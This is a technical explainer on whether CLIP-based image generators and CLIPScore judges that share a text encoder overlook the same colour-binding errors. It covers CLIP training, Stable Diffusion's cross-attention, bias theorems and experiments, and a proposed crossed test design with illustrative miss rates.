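# Shared text encoders in image generators and the models that judge them

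## How a prompt reaches the image generator and the CLIP-based judge

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. Examples include Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the best-known family whose weights anyone can download. Having people check whether an image fits its prompt is slow and costs money, so developers often use a judge, a second model that scores the match. A common score, CLIPScore, uses CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. Stable Diffusion also processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder.

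The generator and the judge may therefore start from the same text encoder. Suppose a prompt asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, and the generator produces a blue cube and a red sphere. If the encoder doesn't clearly represent which colour belongs to which shape, a judge built on it might score the faulty image as highly as a correct one. Whether this happens depends first on which parts the two models share.

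### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The similarity of the two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

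Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 matching image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. Training raises the similarity of the matching pairs and lowers that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs. The loss measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch, and the right image for each caption, then averages the two results. A learned scaling factor sets how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect these choices.

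Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this too slow to scale. Matching whole captions to images was much more efficient. It is also an easier task, because a caption's vector only has to contain enough information to identify the right image in the batch.

The text encoder is a transformer with twelve layers. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts them between a start marker and an end marker, and computes a vector, called a token state, for each token and marker. The encoder uses causal masking, so each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Radford and colleagues used the mask to keep the option of starting from a pretrained language model. Ethan Smith, in notes on CLIP, illustrates the effect of masking with the sentence "A bat flew through the air". The state at "bat" is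 computed without "flew", so it cannot indicate whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

The end marker comes after all the words, so its state can include information from the whole caption. CLIP takes that state from the top layer, normalizes it and multiplies it by a learned matrix. The result is the pooled embedding, the single vector that CLIP compares with the image vector during training. Training shapes the states at the other tokens only through what they contribute to the pooled embedding.

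CLIP comes in several versions, such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. These names describe the image encoder. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, the letter gives the encoder's size, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts an image into. Each version also has its own text encoder, trained alongside the image encoder. A generator "with CLIP ViT-L/14" usually contains only the text encoder, not the image encoder that the name describes.

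### From the prompt to an image in Stable Diffusion 1

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed the design that Stable Diffusion follows. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and can expand it back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. Generation starts with random noise on this grid. Guided by the prompt, a denoising network removes the noise over a series of steps, often 50, and the autoencoder then turns the clean grid into an image.

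Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion 1 instead uses a fixed, pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder, according to Hugging Face's model card *stable diffusion v1 4*, which credits the idea to the Imagen paper. That paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), justifies freezing the encoder as a way to save computation, since developers can then compute all the text vectors before training starts. Freezing also means that the generator's encoder keeps the weights CLIP had when its training ended, and a judge can load the same weights.

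The prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" has seven words. These common words are probably one token each, which would make nine tokens with the two markers. Padding then fills the sequence to a fixed length of 77. (Radford and colleagues give the maximum as 76, but *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) reports 77 positions for the same CLIP encoder.) Each state in Stable Diffusion 1 has 768 numbers, according to the version comparison in *SDXL* (Podell, English et al., 2023), so the denoising network receives a table of 77 rows and 768 columns.

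Because of causal masking, the state in each row can reflect only its own token and the ones before it. The state at "red" reflects only "a red". The state at "cube" reflects "a red cube", and would be the same if the rest of the prompt described a green sphere. Every state from "sphere" onwards can reflect the full prompt, and because the padding comes after the last word, this includes 70 of the 77 states.

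The table enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which compute

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q holds one query vector for each position in the image grid. K and V hold a key vector and a value vector for each of the 77 token states, and d is the length of a query or key. Learned matrices produce Q, K and V. At a position where a cube is taking shape, the layer compares the query with all 77 keys and converts the results into 77 weights that add up to one. It then averages the 77 values using those weights and passes the result on. If much of the weight falls on "red", the result pushes that part of the image towards red. Several layers do this at every denoising step. No separate channel carries the fact that red goes with the cube, so the pairing has to come from the token states and the weights.

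Samplers usually strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. They run the denoising network once with the prompt and once without it, then combine the two noise predictions as w × (with prompt) + (1 − w) × (without prompt). At w = 1 the guidance has no effect, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Saharia and colleagues report that this improves the match to the text but can make images look oversaturated and unnatural.

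### From the prompt to a score in CLIPScore

In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed their metric for image captioning, where it scores a caption written for a given photograph. Evaluators of image generators use the same calculation to score an image generated from a given prompt.

In the standard version, the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 receives the caption with the words "A photo depicts" in front of it and returns a pooled embedding of 512 numbers. The image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel version of the image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and returns another 512. Then

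CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

If the image of the cube and the sphere has a cosine of 0.30 with its prompt, its CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. An image with a cosine of 0.26 would score 0.65, and one with a negative cosine would score 0. For a set of images, the evaluator averages the scores.

The factor of 2.5 makes the score easier to read. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and their values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over roughly 0 to 1. The rescaled score can still exceed 1, up to a mathematical maximum of 2.5. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives this bound correctly, but *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the score as lying between 0 and 1.

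Papers on image generators often omit the factor of 2.5. Esser and colleagues report "CLIP" values between 0.200 and 0.256, which appear to be plain cosines; on Hessel's scale they would be 0.50 to 0.64. The factor does not change the order of two images with positive cosines, but readers comparing scores across papers have to check whether it was applied.

CLIPScore became popular because of its results on captions. On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of photographs with expert ratings of their captions, Hessel and colleagues measured a rank correlation with human judgment of 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. The best earlier metric scored 50.1 and, unlike CLIPScore, needed human-written reference captions. They also tested pairs of captions in which one had a single wrong noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", and CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher in 87.2% of pairs. This is good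 evidence that the score responds to wrong objects, but not that it responds to swapped colours, because a caption with its colours swapped contains exactly the same words as the original.

### Which parts the generator and the judge share

The overlap is greatest when the judge uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and the generator is Stable Diffusion 1. Both then contain the same tokenizer, token vector table and twelve transformer layers, with identical weights. After those layers, the generator passes all 77 token states to its cross-attention layers, while the judge keeps only the state at the end marker and projects it into the pooled embedding. The judge also needs CLIP's image encoder, which the generator doesn't use.

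The generator and the judge therefore get different information from their shared encoder. The state at "cube" may hold the fact that the cube is red even if the pooled embedding has lost it, in which case only the generator has access to that fact. If no token state holds it, it is missing from both. The judge can also go wrong when its image encoder, which is not shared, fails to register which object has which colour.

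Later generators take different outputs from their text encoders. According to Stability AI's model card, Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the text encoder of OpenCLIP ViT-H, and according to the company's README for the project, the token states come from the second-to-last layer. Stable Diffusion XL, described by Podell and colleagues, joins the states of two text encoders side by side and adds the pooled embedding of the larger one as a further input.

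Esser and colleagues use two CLIP encoders in Stable Diffusion 3, along with T5, a language model trained only on text. They give the network the pooled embeddings from both CLIP encoders, but they note that a pooled vector retains only coarse information about the text, so the network also needs the token states. They also replace cross-attention with joint attention, in which image and text vectors update each other. Imagen uses T5 and no CLIP encoder.

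*ConceptAttention* (2025) groups FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, with Stable Diffusion 3 as a multimodal diffusion transformer, but that classification doesn't identify its text encoders. FLUX.1 is usually described as combining CLIP ViT-L/14 with T5-XXL, which the table marks as unconfirmed.

| Generator | Text encoders | Text input to the image network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 77 token states of 768 numbers | Hugging Face; Podell and colleagues |
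| Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Token states of 1,024 numbers | Stability AI; Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Token states of 2,048 numbers; pooled embedding from ViT-bigG/14 | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, T5-v1.1-XXL | 154 token states of 4,096 numbers (77 from CLIP, 77 from T5); both CLIP pooled embeddings | Esser and colleagues |
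| Imagen | T5-XXL | All token states; one vector pooled from them | Saharia and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | None |

OpenCLIP, which appears three times in the table, is an open re-creation of CLIP with its own weights. *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, a post from the organization LAION, announced versions L/14, H/14 and g/14 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. The original CLIP also has an L/14, with the same architecture but different weights, so "we used CLIP L/14" can be ambiguous. Two models with different weights may still not be independent, because they can share training data. Stable Diffusion 1 learned to generate images by training on LAION-2B, so a judge built on one of these OpenCLIP models has learned from the same collection of images and captions.

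Judges vary as much as generators do in the encoders they use. ViT-B/32 is the published default for CLIPScore, and captioning work such as *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) uses it. Developers of generators often choose larger versions of CLIP.

| CLIP version used for scoring | Where | Generators with the same text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | Original CLIPScore, Hessel and colleagues | None in the table above |
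| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | Training experiments for Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1, XL and 3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Comparison of Stable Diffusion versions, Podell and colleagues | None in the table above |

When the original CLIPScore is used to grade Stable Diffusion 1, the generator's text encoder and the judge have the same training data and objective but separate weights. They share weights only if the judge uses ViT-L/14. Even then, the effect of the overlap depends on which models are compared. Esser and colleagues used a ViT-L/14 judge to compare training methods for models that all had the same three text encoders, so the overlap gave none of them an obvious advantage over the others.

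### T5, a text encoder trained without images

Raffel and colleagues at Google introduced T5, the Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 treats every language task, from translation to classification, as turning one text into another. Its main training task is span corruption, which replaces groups of words with placeholders and has the model supply the missing words (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). From the example prompt it might remove "cube" and "blue", leaving "a red … and a … sphere". The text comes from C4, a large cleaned collection of web pages, and *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) adds that the training mixture included supervised tasks. T5 has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, but image generators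 keep only the encoder. The encoder has no causal mask, so the state at "cube" can also reflect the blue sphere that comes later. T5 is trained without images, so it has no vector that can be compared with an image vector to get a score.

### What counts as a binding error

In a binding error, an image contains the requested objects and attributes but has an attribute on the wrong object. A clear example is a blue cube and a red sphere generated from the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere". The image would be correct if the colors in the prompt were swapped. Podell and colleagues show an example from Stable Diffusion XL, where the prompt described a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves but the image shows a red hat and blue gloves. They suspect that the text encoders are part of the cause.

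Other failures can look similar in a table of results. If the image shows only a red cube, an object is missing. If it shows two red cubes beside a blue sphere, the count is wrong. If the prompt puts the cube to the left of the sphere and the image puts it on the right, the spatial relation is wrong, even if both objects have the right colour. A red cube with a red sphere is a borderline case. The red has spread to the wrong object, but the image falls outside the strict definition because the requested blue is missing. Podell and colleagues call such spreading "concept bleeding", a looser term that they also apply to the penguin.

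These distinctions matter when reading benchmark figures. GenEval, a benchmark that Esser and colleagues use, has separate categories for several of these abilities. Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeds on 76% of its prompts about the colour of an object, 38% of those that ask for two objects, 35% of those about counting and 4% of those about position. On colour attribution, where two objects each need their own colour, it succeeds on 6%. A model that produces two objects in only 38% of cases will fail many colour-attribution prompts because one of the objects is missing, so the other 94% are not all binding errors. To measure how often a judge overlooks binding errors, people must first pick out the images in which both objects are present but their colours are swapped.

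## Why a shared text encoder could hide the generator's errors, and how to test it

Suppose CLIP's text encoder returned identical token states for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the swapped prompt, "a blue cube and a red sphere". Stable Diffusion 1 receives only these states from the prompt, so it would produce the same distribution of images for both. An image that is right for one prompt is wrong for the other. If 70% of the images were right for the original prompt, at most 30% could be right for the swapped one, and the average across the two prompts could not exceed 50%.

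A judge with the same text encoder would fail on the same pair of prompts. Its pooled embedding comes from one of those states, so equal states give equal pooled embeddings, and any image would get the same score under both prompts. *LightFair* (2025) uses this combination of models, scoring images from Stable Diffusion with CLIP ViT-L/14.

The argument also works for Stable Diffusion 2 and a judge built on OpenCLIP ViT-H. This generator takes its states from the second-to-last layer, but the last layer computes its output from those states, so two prompts with equal states also have equal pooled embeddings. The argument is slightly weaker for the standard CLIPScore, which puts "A photo depicts" in front of the prompt. The generator doesn't, so two prompts with equal states in the generator could in principle have different states in the judge.

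The reverse does not hold, because two prompts can have the same pooled embedding but different token states. If a simplified encoder computed its end-marker state by averaging the word vectors, the two prompts would get the same average because they contain the same seven words, and the judge could not tell them apart. The generator still could, because it also receives the state at "cube", which may reflect "a red cube" in one prompt and "a blue cube" in the other.

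Something like this may happen with the real models. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) used Stable Diffusion and Imagen to choose between descriptions of an image, and both sometimes matched colours to the right objects in tests where CLIP did no better than chance. The paper names cross-attention as one advantage the generators have over CLIP.

### When the token states are close but not equal

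The token states of the two example prompts can't be identical, if only because one prompt has "red" where the other has "blue". In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) proved a version of the generator's half of the argument for prompts whose embeddings are close but not identical. They study gender bias and ask, for example, what happens if the embedding of "nurse" is very close to that of "woman nurse".

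Their theorem concerns the generator's score function, which has nothing to do with a judge's score. At each moment t of the denoising process, the score function s_t(x, y) gives the direction in which the noisy image x should change, given the prompt embedding y. Kuchlous and colleagues assume that it is L-Lipschitz in y, which means that moving the embedding by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance:

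‖s_t(x, y) − s_t(x, y′)‖ ≤ L · ‖y − y′‖

They measure the difference between two distributions of images by their total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. The theorem states that if

‖y − y′‖ ≤ ε / (√T · L)

where T is the length of the denoising process, the image distributions for y and y′ are within total variation ε of each other.

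The proof starts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Both denoising processes start from the same kind of noise, so the images can only differ because the score functions push them in different directions along the way. Girsanov's theorem, a result about random processes, turns this into a bound:

KL ≤ ∫₀ᵀ E‖s_t(x_t, y) − s_t(x_t, y′)‖² dt

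By the Lipschitz assumption, the term inside the integral is never more than L²‖y − y′‖², so over a process of length T

KL ≤ T · L² · ‖y − y′‖²

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2). If the embeddings are as close as the theorem requires, KL is at most ε², so total variation is at most ε/√2, which is less than ε.

For the gender case, Kuchlous and colleagues also assume that the images for "woman nurse" and "man nurse" hardly overlap, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − ε. If the images for "nurse" are within ε of those for "woman nurse", then by the triangle inequality they are at least 1 − 2ε away from those for "man nurse", so the generator produces almost only women for the prompt "nurse".

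Kuchlous and colleagues do not apply the theorem to swapped prompts, but the part about ε does not depend on gender. For Stable Diffusion 1, y would be the whole table of 77 token states. If the generator produces a correct image for the original prompt with probability a, it must produce the same kind of image for the swapped prompt, where it is wrong, with probability at least a − ε. Its average accuracy over the two prompts is therefore at most (1 + ε)/2, which is 55% when ε = 0.1.

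The theorem is useful only if the embeddings are extremely close, as Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge. They do not estimate L for any real generator. With invented values of T = 1 and L = 10, the distance would have to be 0.01 or less to guarantee ε = 0.1, and at 0.1 or more the theorem would guarantee nothing, because total variation never exceeds 1. Classifier-free guidance with a weight of w makes the requirement stricter by multiplying L by w, because the prediction without the prompt is the same in both cases and cancels out. The states at "red" and "blue" will also keep the two tables apart, whether or not the encoder has recorded which colour belongs to which shape. A generator that mixes up the colours of such a pair probably does so for reasons that this theorem doesn't cover.

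### Evidence from gender bias and from similar prompts

Kuchlous and colleagues also tested whether biased embeddings can skew a generator's images when the training data are balanced. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic images, 6,000 each of male and female nurses, male and female philosophers, and men and women with no stated profession. They encoded the prompts with word vectors trained on news text instead of with CLIP. Earlier research had documented biases in these vectors. "Nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man" (cosine similarity of 0.441 against 0.255), "philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290 against 0.176), and "person" is about equally close to both.

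The finished model produced women in 59.6% of its images of nurses, 50.4% of its images of persons and 44.6% of its images of philosophers, which is the order one would expect from the embeddings. The paper gives 200 images per prompt in its table but 170 in its text. Two reviewers removed unusable images, leaving 109 nurses, 139 persons and 130 philosophers, and the percentages match these lower counts. With so few images, the result for philosophers is compatible with an even split and the one for nurses is borderline, although the 15-point difference between the two is harder to attribute to chance. The reviewers also removed more than a third of the nurse images, some because they could not identify the person's gender, which may have shifted the shares.

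Kuchlous and colleagues compared 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found a mild correlation between the gender bias of a profession's CLIP embedding and the share of men in the images the model generated for that profession. They used CLIP ViT-B/32 to classify the images as showing men or women, so a bias common to CLIP models could have affected both measurements.

To test the judging model, the researchers collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored each photograph against both "doctor" and "nurse".

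| Prompt | Photographs of men | Photographs of women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.020 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

Both rows use the same photographs, so better pictures of one gender can't explain why men score higher under one prompt and lower under the other. Kuchlous and colleagues call the figures cosine similarities, but Hessel and colleagues found that cosines between images and captions generally stayed below about 0.4, so these values are probably rescaled. From the numbers in the table, a generator producing only male doctors and female nurses would score about 2.5% higher than a balanced one. Kuchlous and colleagues put the difference at over 5%, which fits a comparison with a generator that produces only female doctors and male nurses.

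This is good evidence that CLIPScore can reward a stereotype that a CLIP-based generator may also have. But the photographs came from the web, so the experiment can't show whether CLIPScore penalizes errors less when the generator uses the same encoder.

Kuchlous and colleagues reduced the bias by scoring each image under "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score. The result stayed roughly constant as the proportion of men changed, whereas averaging the image vectors before scoring didn't help. This remedy wouldn't work for binding errors, because keeping the higher score of the original and swapped prompts would give full credit to images with the colours the wrong way round.

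Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, looked more directly at prompts with similar CLIP embeddings. Their system searches collections of captions for pairs that are close in CLIP but differ in meaning according to another text encoder, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then describes the patterns in these pairs and writes new ones. The researchers made images for 100 such pairs with Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and labelled them without knowing how each pair was chosen. At least one of the two images was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% of control pairs produced without the search for similar embeddings. Pairs with more similar CLIP embeddings also failed more often.

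This fits the idea that the generators fail where CLIP's text embeddings are too similar. However, Tong and colleagues also gave 27 prompts from their paper's figures to DeepFloyd, a generator that uses T5, and 70.8% also failed. Many of these prompts seem to be difficult for image generators whatever their text encoder, so CLIP does not necessarily cause a CLIP-based generator's errors.

### How much close text embeddings limit the judge

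The judge's half of the argument has its own version for embeddings that are close but not equal. Let v be the image vector and u and u′ the pooled embeddings of the two prompts, all scaled to length 1. Then

|v·u − v·u′| = |v·(u − u′)| ≤ ‖u − u′‖ = √(2 − 2cos(u, u′))

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings by 2.5 and replaces negative values with 0. Replacing negative values can't widen the gap between two scores, so one image's scores under two prompts with text embeddings u and u′ can differ by at most 2.5 × √(2 − 2cos(u, u′)).

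| Cosine between the two prompts | Largest possible difference in CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.995 | 0.25 |
| 0.9998 | 0.05 |

Two prompts with a cosine of 0.98 can still receive CLIPScores that differ by as much as 0.5, about half of the range in which CLIPScores usually fall. The bound keeps the two scores within 0.05 of each other only when the cosine reaches about 0.9998. Kuchlous and colleagues measured cosines between 0.918 and 0.978 when they compared twelve occupations with their "male" and "female" versions in CLIP. None of these is high enough to prevent the judge from scoring the prompts differently.

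High cosine similarities between texts are also normal in CLIP. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) measured values of 0.70 to 0.90 between prompts and much lower values between prompts and images. According to *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026), image and text vectors lie in two separate regions, so vectors in the same region are naturally closer together than vectors in different regions.

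This separation undermines another theorem by Kuchlous and colleagues, under which a judge's text embeddings alone can reveal its bias. If the judge's average error is at most α for images of each gender, and these images match "doctor" equally well, then the cosines of "doctor" with "male doctor" and "female doctor" can differ by at most 4α + 2ε, where ε is the distance between an image vector and the text vector of the matching prompt. At an image-text cosine of 0.4, ε is already about 1.1, so 2ε is larger than 2. Two cosines can never differ by more than 2, so real CLIP embeddings satisfy the bound however biased the judge is. The scores of the photographs are much stronger evidence of the bias.

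The direction of the image vector determines the judge's verdict. When both cosines are positive, the difference between the two scores is exactly 2.5 × ‖u − u′‖ × cos(v, u − u′). If the image vector is at right angles to u − u′, the scores are equal even when the text embeddings are far apart.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) suggests that CLIP's problem lies in how it compares text with images. For simple synthetic scenes, a linear classifier recovered each object's colour from the pooled text embedding almost perfectly, although CLIP was close to chance at matching images with the right captions. A learned linear transformation of the text embeddings improved the matching. If this also holds for ordinary prompts, the judge misses errors such as swapped colours mainly because of this comparison, a step the generator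 doesn't perform.

The image encoder, which the generator lacks, can also cause a judge to miss errors. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images that look clearly different but whose CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95. A judge that gives two such images nearly the same vector will give them similar scores for any prompt.

### A weak judge, a correlated blind spot and a same-encoder advantage

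A judge may give a faulty image a high score because the judge is weak, not because it shares an encoder with the generator. In that case, it misses binding errors at a similar rate whichever generator made them.

A judge has a correlated blind spot when it misses more of one generator's errors because the two share a component. This could happen if the shared encoder represents "a red cube and a blue sphere" in a way that better fits a blue cube and a red sphere. The generator would then tend to produce the scene with the colors swapped, and the judge would tend to score it highly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in language models that grade multiple-choice answers, where the judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have chosen itself. Because models often make the same mistakes by coincidence, Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a measure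 of this overlap that corrects for chance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), they found that language-model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

A generator has a same-encoder advantage when sharing a text encoder with the judge raises its score without improving its images. A blind spot can cause this, because errors the judge misses raise the average score. The advantage could also exist without a blind spot, for example if a CLIP judge added 0.02 to the score of every image from a CLIP-based generator, correct or not. *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (2023) raises this concern about its own use of CLIP scores, but responds that the CLIP text encoder only supplied prompt vectors and that the training did not optimize for CLIP score. That removes one possible cause of inflated scores, but the generator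 and the judge could still make the same mistakes about a prompt.

Work on language models shows that a weak judge can look like a biased one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies in which language models seemed to favour their own answers. Where the judge's own answer was wrong, they substituted another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it. On average, the judges' uncertainty about difficult questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. If a CLIP judge misses many of Stable Diffusion's errors, the same kind of control is needed before attributing the misses to a shared text encoder.

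### Crossing two generators with two judges

To compute a miss rate, evaluators need a rule for when a judge has missed an error. They can have people confirm that each image shows the swapped prompt, and then have the judge score the image against both the original and the swapped prompt. The judge has missed the error if it scores the image at least as high against the original prompt as against the swapped one. This comparison avoids a fixed cutoff, such as a CLIPScore of 0.7, which would be arbitrary because typical scores vary with the prompt and the CLIP version.

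By this definition, a judge with random scores would miss about half of the errors. A judge could also score one wording higher regardless of the image, so the test should use each prompt of a pair as the original equally often. A miss rate well above 50% would then mean that the judge's scores are wrong more often than chance.

The decisive test needs two generators, one conditioned on CLIP and one on T5, and two judges, one that shares the CLIP generator's text encoder and one with no CLIP component. Each judge grades the confirmed binding errors from both generators. The miss rates below are invented to show the calculation.

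| Errors made by | CLIP judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-conditioned generator | 80% | 30% |
| T5-conditioned generator | 65% | 25% |

The CLIP judge's 80% miss rate on the CLIP generator's errors is weak evidence that the shared encoder hides them, because the judge also misses 65% of the errors from a generator that does not use CLIP. The independent judge misses only 25% of that second generator's errors, so the CLIP judge is weak even when it shares no encoder with the generator. The CLIP generator's errors also seem to be harder to detect, since the independent judge misses 30% of them, which is 5 points more. The CLIP judge misses 15 points more. Subtracting the 5 points leaves 10, which is the test's estimate of the shared encoder's effect.

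This subtraction assumes that harder images add the same number of points to every judge's miss rate, but they might instead multiply every rate by the same factor. The independent judge's rate rises by a factor of 1.2, from 25% to 30%. The same factor would take the CLIP judge from 65% to 78%, leaving only 2 points to attribute to the shared encoder. With results like these, the conclusion would depend on which assumption about difficulty is right, and we couldn't determine that from the four miss rates alone.

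Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing images that are similarly difficult to judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same concern, that a strong model's failures may be subtler and therefore harder to judge, by grouping answers according to how all of its judges assessed them. Self-preference weakened in some cases but never disappeared. For images, evaluators could group errors by how long people need to notice them, or use only prompts on which both generators made a binding error. The second option would remove prompts on which only the CLIP generator fails, and those may be the prompts where CLIP's text encoder causes the failure.

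The two generators should also differ as little as possible apart from the text encoder. The cleanest comparison would be to train the same image network twice on the same data, once with CLIP and once with T5. If the evaluators compare finished products instead, differences in size, training data or image style could make one generator's errors easier for a particular judge to detect.

A second CLIP judge with different weights would help identify what kind of sharing matters. If the 10 points appear with ViT-L/14 but not with ViT-B/32 or an OpenCLIP model, the shared weights are the likely cause. If the 10 points appear with all of them, the cause is more likely something CLIP models have in common, such as their training objective or similar data.

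If we treat the four invented rates as independent, the test would need a little over 300 confirmed binding errors from each generator to bring the standard error of the 10-point result down to 5 points. Fewer would be enough if both judges tend to miss the same images. People would have to inspect many more images to find these errors, since most images are correct or fail in some other way.

The same crossed design can measure a same-encoder advantage if average scores replace miss rates. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to image captions on a much larger scale in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models that process both images and text wrote captions for 4,500 photographs, and each model then graded the captions of all twelve, giving about 1.3 million scores. Koyama and colleagues standardized the scores first by judge, to remove differences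 in strictness, and then by caption writer, to remove differences in quality. Every model rated its own captions higher than the other judges' scores would predict.

Some models of the same family also favoured each other's captions, which Koyama and colleagues tentatively attribute to reused components and overlapping training data. Of these results, this is the closest to a shared text encoder. The standardized values measure how far a judge stands out from the other eleven, but not how many points its favourites gain.

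Human ratings strengthen the comparison because they show directly whether the favoured outputs are better. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used them to check whether language-model judges favoured answers from their own family. For each question, it took a judge's deviation from its average score, subtracted the human rater's deviation, and then subtracted the average effect among judges from other families. The remaining own-family preferences were +0.028, −0.035 and −0.008 standard deviations for the three families, and none was statistically significant.

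## What CLIP's text encoder loses about binding, and how the error reaches the image

A CLIP judge can share a generator's binding errors only if some of them begin in the text encoder. If the encoder produces good token states and Stable Diffusion's image network mishandles them, sharing the encoder does not make the judge more likely to miss the mistake. Researchers have tried to locate the fault by testing what CLIP's text vectors contain, and by changing those vectors while keeping the image network fixed.

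### Rebuilding captions from the pooled embedding

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a T5 model as a decoder to rebuild captions from their pooled embeddings. The decoder received one embedding at a time through a learned linear layer. They trained it on only the text of Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captions from the web.

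The researchers then tested the decoder on 18,100 new prompts, from "a cat" to "an orange cat and a brown dog". They paired the nouns at random so the decoder couldn't rely on common pairings to reconstruct a prompt, and they counted only word-for-word matches as correct. The table includes two encoders for comparison: negCLIP, a CLIP ViT-B/32 that other researchers fine-tuned with shuffled captions as wrong answers, and SBERT, a sentence encoder trained on text alone.

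| Encoder | Average over prompts | Prompts like "an orange cat" | Prompts like "an orange cat and a brown dog" | Wrong order when the words were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.2% | 38.2% | 17.8% | 51.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.5% | 81.8% | 23.6% | 55.5% |
| negCLIP | 28.6% | 42.2% | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| SBERT | 41.6% | 91.8% | 32.8% | 44.2% |

The average leaves out prompts with numbers or negations, and the last column covers prompts in which each attribute must match a particular object. For ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1 uses, adding a second object with its own colour cut the success rate from 81.8% to 23.6%. Even when the decoder's output contained all the right words, they were in the wrong order more than half of the time. Some of these reorderings may be harmless, since a word-for-word comparison also rejects "a brown dog and an orange cat". SBERT's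 44.2% suggests that an encoder can scramble attributes even if it was never trained on images.

To check that the decoder was capable enough, Kamath and colleagues trained another T5 model to compress each caption into a single vector from which it could be rebuilt. The decoder then recovered 92.9% of the prompts. A single vector can therefore hold the pairing, although CLIP's training never required captions to be recoverable. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder might write "a dog chasing a cat" for "a cat chasing a dog" because the former is more common.

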